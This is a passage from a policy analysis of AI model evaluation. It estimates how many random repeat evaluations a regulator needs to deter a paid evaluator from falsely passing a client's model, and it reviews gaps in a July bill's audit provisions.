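To make honesty more profitable for Osier, the body has to repeat about 32% of evaluations if the repeats are thorough, and nearly all of them if they are superficial. Capping the share of Osier's income that comes from Larkfield would reduce the number of repeats needed. If that share were 15% instead of 40%, honesty would be more profitable above a 7.5% chance of exposure, and thorough repeats of about 11% of evaluations would be enough.

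The body could also focus on the models that nobody else can test. If evaluators do 40 evaluations a year, half of them on models that stay inside the company, repeating 32% of them all would mean about 13 repeats. But the chance of exposure for public models is already 30% in the example, so the body could repeat 32% of the 20 internal evaluations and do only six or seven. A government institute could do that many itself, which partly answers Weil's doubts about staff. The body should still repeat a few evaluations of public models, or evaluators would learn that it never checks those.

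The calculation assumes that Osier knows its pass is false. Back-checks don't deter an evaluator that believes its own biased judgement, but they can show it how biased its scores are. The calculation also assumes that the second evaluator is honest. Two firms that regularly check each other may agree to be lenient with each other, as the big American audit firms apparently did before 2002, so neither the developer nor the first evaluator should choose who repeats the evaluation.

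The July bill includes parts of such a system. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a finding, and both the IVO and the developer would have to keep the full report and its supporting materials for at least five years. But the bill doesn't require random checks or a different IVO for the second assessment, and its record-keeping rule doesn't mention the model. If Larkfield had replaced or retrained the model by the time the order came, the second IVO could read Osier's files but not repeat its tests.
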